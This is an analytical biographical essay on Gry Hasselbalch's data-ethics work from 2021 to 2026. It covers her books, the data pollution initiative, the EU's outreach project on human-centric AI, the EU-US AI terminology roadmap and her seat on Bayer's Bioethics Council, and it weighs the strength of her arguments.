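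Her main positive example is IEEE P7006, the unfinished standard for personal AI agents. The working group's draft principles included a "kill switch" that would let users stop or reverse their agent's actions, and a readable record of every decision. These illustrate well what her questions could lead to, but they are not an independent test because she was vice-chair of the group, as she says in a note.

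### Studying her own committees

P7006 is one of several cases in which Hasselbalch studied something she had helped to make. She calls her method active and embedded participation, meaning that the researcher joins the field to understand it from within. In the 2019 article she discloses her committee seats and her role at DataEthics.eu. She also argues that no definition of data ethics is free of values and politics, so researchers should say where they stand. In the article's formal statement, she nevertheless declares no competing interests that influenced the text.

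By taking part, Hasselbalch gathered material that an outsider would probably have missed. Official minutes are unlikely to record an argument about Google Docs, and few people outside the group would have noticed why one word in a title mattered. But readers often have only her account of what happened in the room. She names her positions, so readers can tell which way she might lean. To correct for any bias, she would have needed to interview members who disagreed with her.

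The gap is clearest in the 2021 article, where Hasselbalch writes that the group's own process would be a relevant subject for a data interest analysis but analyses only the text of the guidelines. That text cannot show who had the red lines removed, or why. Her method suited that question, and she had been a member of the group, but she doesn't explain why she left the process out. She may have felt bound by loyalty or confidentiality.

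### The thesis and the book

Hasselbalch submitted her thesis, *Data Ethics of Power – A Human Approach to Big Data and AI*, in January 2021 and defended it on 13 April. Jens-Erik Mai supervised it. According to the University of Copenhagen's notice of the defence, the members of the assessment committee were Klaus Bruhn Jensen of Copenhagen, Simone van der Hof of Leiden University and Safiya Umoja Noble of UCLA, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*.

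In *Data Ethics of Power*, a DataEthics.eu article about the thesis, Hasselbalch compares two cases eighty years apart. In the first, a famous philosopher of Jewish descent had to register with the Paris police under new antisemitic laws. In the second, Detroit police arrested a man in 2020 for a crime he had not committed because facial recognition software had misidentified him. She argues that data systems have always reinforced power, but that people now live inside them and no longer face just one regime's register. Data ethics is itself a form of power, because whoever defines the ethical problem influences which solutions others consider.

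Hasselbalch's human approach acknowledges that people hand decisions in courts, hospitals and welfare offices to machines because these decisions are difficult and humans often make them badly. She replies that humans can recognise this and criticise themselves, while a data process cannot, so humans should keep making the decisions. Her argument supports keeping people in charge more strongly than it supports excluding software. A caseworker's capacity for self-criticism does little for her client if she never uses it, and a statistical check might reveal a bias she missed.

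Under this approach, designers would give people some power over the systems that judge them. Hasselbalch's example is a welfare dashboard that shows social workers statistics and a fraud risk score for each claimant. A different design would let claimants see their data, add to it and correct mistakes. Regulators would have to ask whether a system serves the purpose of the law or "just barely" complies, and whether outsiders can check it. When ProPublica journalists investigated COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, the company that made it gave them the basics of its formula but not the calculations.

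Some critics think that "human-centric" policy puts the individual, or the human species, above everything else. Hasselbalch answers that her approach concerns humans' responsibility for "life and being in general", not the priority of the individual. This is hard to reconcile with her July 2021 article, in which she looks for designs that benefit "the individual human being" and praises P7006 for putting that person first. The difference matters when, for example, a personal AI agent is convenient for its owner but uses a lot of energy.

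Edward Elgar published the book version, *Data Ethics of Power: A Human Approach in the Big Data and AI Era*, at the end of 2021. At an event that December, described in John Cabot University's *Data Ethics of Power*, Smuha welcomed the change from "human-centric" to "human" because it left room for responsibility towards more than humans. At the same event, Hasselbalch spoke about love as a new kind of power, an idea she took from the philosopher Henri Bergson.

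Most of the praise on the publisher's page for the book is endorsements. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who also spoke at the December event, calls it "an instant classic". Aimee van Wynsberghe, who had been on the EU expert group with Hasselbalch, also endorses it. The independent review on the page is by K J Whitehair in *CHOICE*, a magazine that helps academic libraries choose books. Whitehair praises Hasselbalch's depth of knowledge and her attention to how power and data ethics affect each other, and "highly" recommends the book for undergraduates, but does not test its theory.

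## International AI policy, data pollution and "Human Power", 2021 to 2026

In June 2021, half a year before her book on data ethics and power came out, Hasselbalch began the Data Pollution & Power initiative at the University of Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab. Her former expert-group colleague Aimee van Wynsberghe had founded the lab. The initiative was due to end in May 2022, according to DataEthics.eu's *Data Pollution & Power*. Hasselbalch was its principal investigator and worked independently of DataEthics.eu, which helped to spread the results. She led a group of researchers from fields including healthcare, fashion and political science, and their white paper appeared in 2022.

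### Data as pollution

Hasselbalch told van Wynsberghe that she had been thinking about how societies responded to industrial pollution. Because pollution was concrete, the effort to reduce it led to environmental laws, changed the car industry and created green technology. She wanted a similar movement for data. In *New White Paper*, she defines data pollution as "the unsustainable handling and distribution of data resources", which harms people's natural, social and personal environments.

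She divides the harm into eight domains. Nature is the closest to ordinary pollution, since AI has a carbon footprint. The democracy domain covers the balance of information between citizens and the state, and the human rights domain covers governments' and internet platforms' interest in collecting data. The other domains are science and innovation, infrastructure, decision-making, global opportunities and time. On global opportunities, she writes that data pollution "is colonialism", because rich countries have gained most from AI while the harm is worst for people who already had little power. Time is the hardest domain to follow, but she seems to mean that an AI system keeps only the parts of people's pasts that are useful to its owners and treats the rest as if it had not happened.

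In *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe trace the term "data pollution" to the security expert Bruce Schneier, who in 2006 called the flood of data the pollution problem of the information age. Dennis Hirsch and Jonathan King later advised businesses to manage data spills and discrimination as they manage environmental damage. In 2019 the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar proposed an "environmental law for data protection", arguing that careless use of data harms public institutions as well as the individuals concerned.

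Hasselbalch adds the question of power, which she examines at three levels. At the design level, a developer in Argentina may depend on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, which limits her choices. At the institutional level, a social media company in Silicon Valley has to apply the GDPR to its European users while profiting from their data. At the global level, countries with different legal systems and business interests negotiate shared rules.

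The pollution comparison works well for harm to outsiders. Someone who uploads a phone's address book to an app gives away the numbers of friends who never agreed to it, much as a driver's exhaust affects pedestrians. Asking the user for consent does not protect those friends. Each upload does little damage, but a company that collects millions of them can map who knows whom.

The term "data pollution" is better suited to winning attention than to measuring harm or deciding what a law should forbid. Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe themselves call it a "catch-all metaphor". A regulator can count tonnes of carbon dioxide and set a limit, but no unit exists for adding a carbon footprint to a biased welfare decision and a loss of privacy. The harm from a medical record also depends on who holds it and why, while soot harms anyone who breathes it. Remedies can also conflict. If software often misdiagnoses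 patients from a minority, its developer may need to collect more data about them, which reduces one form of data pollution and increases another.

In *Facing the Data Pollution of our Time with a Unified Movement*, Hasselbalch, van Wynsberghe and Yardimci-Geyikci called for an international data regime covering everything from data collection to ownership. They left open who would run it and whether countries would have to comply. They argued more convincingly that countries with a lot of computing power define both the problems of AI and the solutions, while the communities most affected have little say.

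By this time Hasselbalch had become more critical of companies than she had been in her 2016 book. In the white paper's conclusion she mentions Apple, whose chief executive had long set it apart from its competitors by saying that it did not sell user data. But she objects that many companies with ethical policies ignore the advantage they already gained from past data collection and do nothing about their customers' dependence on them.

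### The EU's outreach project and the meaning of "human-centric"

From 2020 to 2024 the EU also financed International Outreach for a Human-Centric Approach to AI (InTouchAI.eu), a project to promote its approach to AI abroad. The contract was worth 2,497,100 euros, according to GFA Consulting Group's *International alliance for a human-centric approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The EU wanted its approach to become a global reference and hoped to prepare an alliance of like-minded countries, beginning with Japan, Canada and Australia. The project's experts supported Commission officials in policy talks, including with the United States and India (European Commission's *European Human-Centric Approaches to AI & Collaborations Shown at PPF & COP27*). They also organised events, and PwC's *Support for International outreach for human-centric artificial intelligence initiative* describes the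 firm's work on an assembly in Madrid in November 2023.

Hasselbalch was the project's senior key expert on AI ethics and its research lead, and she helped the Commission discuss regulation and ethics with other governments. Her starting date is unconfirmed. An undated Bayer profile, *Member of the Bioethics Council*, still lists the post as current, but the European Commission's profile lists it as past, which fits the end of the contract in 2024.

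Hasselbalch, who had studied European policymakers' appeals to European values in her 2019 article, was now helping them present those values to other countries. One difficulty was that "human-centric" had no settled definition. She and Carolina Aguerre, a Uruguayan professor who had belonged to the Bonn group, tried to define it in DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI* (2024). They based the paper on a report for the outreach project and stated that the views were their own.

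Aguerre and Hasselbalch describe four connected meanings of "human-centric". In law, it refers to the AI Act and its way of weighing benefits against risks. In ethics, it refers to fundamental rights and the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. As a direction for technology, it means benefiting humanity as a whole and putting human welfare above the economic success of an AI system. Historically, it is Europe's response since the 1990s to the growth of digital networks and big data.

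Much of this is a list of what the EU has already done. It helps a diplomat explain European policy, but a government in Asia or Latin America could not easily use it to judge its own. The direction is the most general and most demanding part. A government that took it literally would have to reject a profitable system that made people's lives worse, even if the system was legal.

ECDPM, a think tank on international cooperation, reports in *The EU needs a clear pitch for its human-centric approach* that European policymakers struggle to explain how their approach differs from the "people-centred" development that China promotes. Aguerre and Hasselbalch's emphasis on the rule of law offers an answer. If two cities installed the same camera network and crime fell in both, officials in either could say that the cameras serve the people, but perhaps only one city would let residents challenge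 them in an independent court. ECDPM thinks the EU must also show that it cares about economic and social development, because rights alone will not persuade poorer countries.

### The EU–US roadmap

The clearest written evidence of Hasselbalch's diplomatic work comes from the talks with the United States in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, which coordinated policy between the two governments. The council issued the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) on 1 December 2022. The two sides planned to agree on terminology, have their experts exchange information, keep assessing the risks of AI and, in the longer term, build a shared hub of metrics and tools. They would not write standards, because each wanted to keep full autonomy (EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023)).

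In May 2023 the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council launched three expert groups, on terminology, on standards and tools, and on monitoring risks. That month the terminology group published 65 definitions in the first edition of *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. For most terms, the group set a European definition beside an American one and proposed a shared version. The experts did not try to harmonise the two legal systems, and they left out terms that legislators were still negotiating.

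Consumer advocates suspected that the glossary could do harm. According to *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023), EU product safety law already defines "safety" and "risk", and only the EU's Court of Justice may interpret such terms. The glossary has no legal force, but a company in a dispute could cite a looser definition that the EU and US had both approved.

The experts asked for comments in the autumn of 2023 and received 34 contributions. They added 13 terms and amended 24 for the second edition of the *Terminology and Taxonomy*, published at the council's sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024. Another 24 of the original terms had drawn no comments, which the experts interpreted as a sign of "emerging consensus". With so few contributions, the lack of comments may only mean that no contributor had time to read the whole list.

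The second edition names six experts, three from the American standards institute NIST and three from the European side: Irina Orssich of the Commission, Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, and Hasselbalch for InTouchAI.eu. It defines human-centric AI as an approach that prioritises enhancing human abilities over replacing them and aims at human and environmental well-being. It bases this definition on Hasselbalch's work, the EU expert group's guidelines and the work of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Few documents connect her ideas to an official text so directly, although she was one of the six people who chose the sources. The experts also wrote that anyone designing AI around human values must be aware of "the social and economic interests behind AI systems". This is close to her idea of data interests, but the second edition does not credit her for it.

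An older biography on the RegHorizon website says that Hasselbalch was in the working group that both "developed" and carried out the roadmap. The second edition, which is the last known result of the roadmap, confirms only her part in the terminology. It is unconfirmed whether the two sides ever built the shared hub of metrics. By early 2025, DataEthics.eu described her membership of the working group in the past tense.

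### The Nordic group and Bayer's council

DataEthics.eu also refers to her membership of the Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group in the past tense. Nordic Innovation, an organisation under the Nordic Council of Ministers, set up the group in 2023 to develop a common vision and roadmap for ethical AI in the region. Only biographies confirm her membership, and they do not describe her contribution.

Her seat on the Bioethics Council of Bayer, the German pharmaceutical and agricultural company, is better documented. The council first met online in December 2021, and the topics included genome editing. *Bayer establishes Bioethics Council* (Medical Dialogues, April 2023) lists ten members, including Aguerre and Hasselbalch, whom it describes as an "independent scholar". Her DataEthics.eu biography from before March 2025 still listed her as a member. Bayer's profile of her is too out of date to show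 whether she was still a member in late 2026.

Under the council's charter (Bayer, 2022), the company chooses the members, appoints them initially for two years and pays them a modest hourly fee, which they may decline. Members can speak publicly about any topic the council considers, but they sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal confidential information. The council has no power over Bayer's decisions. If Bayer rejects its advice, the company must tell the council why, unless it owes confidentiality to a third party.

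By 2023 AI was a regular part of the council's work. In Bayer's *Bioethics Council* (2023), an interview about a meeting on generative AI, Aguerre advised the company to audit its systems throughout their life and recommended the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which Hasselbalch's EU expert group had written. A Bayer manager said he had learned how important it was for humans to remain in control. He also named Google Cloud as a partner in the company's drug research, while DataEthics.eu refuses sponsorship from Google. In May 2024 the council discussed AI in Bayer's customer service centres and the use of linked data in clinical research.

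A council seat like this lets a critic of corporate power raise objections while a product is still in development and hear about plans that no outsider would see. An expert on data ethics who refused every such invitation would leave these conversations to people who worry less about data.

The public cannot tell what Hasselbalch achieved on the council, because its discussions are confidential and its members may not attribute opinions to one another. If she objected to a use of patients' data and Bayer went ahead, the public would learn of it only if she could describe the case without revealing confidential information. Bayer, however, can publish her name. The charter rules out using the council's work as general approval of the company's practices, but a list of respected ethicists can still reassure people. In her own research, Hasselbalch asks whose interests ethics committees serve,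 and Bayer, an interested party, appoints this committee and makes the final decision. As far as is known, she has not publicly explained why she accepted the seat or how she deals with this.

### Human Power

Hasselbalch's third book on technology, *Human Power*, appeared on 12 March 2025. She had planned it for 2024 under a different subtitle. She wrote it for journalists, policymakers and teachers as well as scholars, drawing on literature, film, music and interviews with artists and politicians. Karamjit Gill reviewed it in the journal *AI & Society*. A promotional speaker biography from BMJ's International Forum calls her books "critically acclaimed".

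Hasselbalch disputes the idea that people are "outdated software" in need of a technological fix. This idea treats human beings as slow, error-prone computers, and progress as correcting or replacing them. She traces it to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and people can only adapt. She argues that human power is not a computational process, so judging people by machines' standards misses what matters about them. In *Human Power*, she names seven traits that set humans apart: creativity, intuition, emotion, life, defiance, love (with compassion) and wisdom. The first part of the book is about these traits, and the second is about a politics that would protect them.

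The claim that machines lack these traits can be partly tested. If creativity means producing something new that experts find valuable, AI systems had shown it by late 2026, for instance with original mathematical proofs. But Hasselbalch asks whether a machine has a creative impulse, which no proof or song can show. Defiance is hard to test for the same reason. Developers can record that an AI agent ignored an instruction, but this doesn't show that it knew what it was risking and why, as a person who disobeys an unjust order does. Test results are even weaker evidence about love and emotion, because a program can write a convincing love letter whether or not it feels anything.

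Hasselbalch's case for what politics should protect does not depend on machines lacking human qualities. A defendant may reasonably want a human judge even if software predicts reoffending more accurately, because a judge has to answer for the sentence. An argument for human judges based on their wisdom will look weaker every time a machine gives advice that seems wiser. A trait is also not worth protecting in every setting just because it is human. A judge's intuition may come from experience or from prejudice against the defendant. Hasselbalch's political case would be stronger if it rested on responsibility, which was already central to her human approach in 2021, than if it rested on a list of things machines cannot do.

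### Europe's digital infrastructure

On 28 June 2025, three months after the book and just before Denmark took over the EU presidency, Hasselbalch posted DataEthics.eu's *An EU Digital Infrastructure Narrative*. In it, she argued that Europe's digital policy has always been about more than technology. In her account, it grew out of the political project that followed the Second World War, and security and alliances have shaped it ever since.

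Her main example was the code of practice for general-purpose AI, the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The code was meant to clarify what the AI Act requires of such models on transparency, risk and copyright, and more than 1,000 interested parties were contributing to it. She wrote, citing the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that American technology companies were putting considerable pressure on the process. The US government's delegation to the EU had also contacted the Commission and several member states to oppose the draft.

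She compared this with a debate she had moderated in 2022 at a forum held by Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. NATO's deputy secretary general, Mircea Geoană, opened it, and the panel discussed how the EU could build military capabilities, including AI, that would let it act alone in an emergency but mainly support its allies.

The examples describe an awkward position for Europe, since the country pressing it to weaken its AI rules is also its most important military ally. Hasselbalch wanted the Danish presidency to give more attention to this wider context. She did not say what Denmark should do if defending the rules put the alliance at risk, or how much Europe should pay for its own technology. She also did not discuss superintelligence, the risk of human extinction or a pause in AI development.
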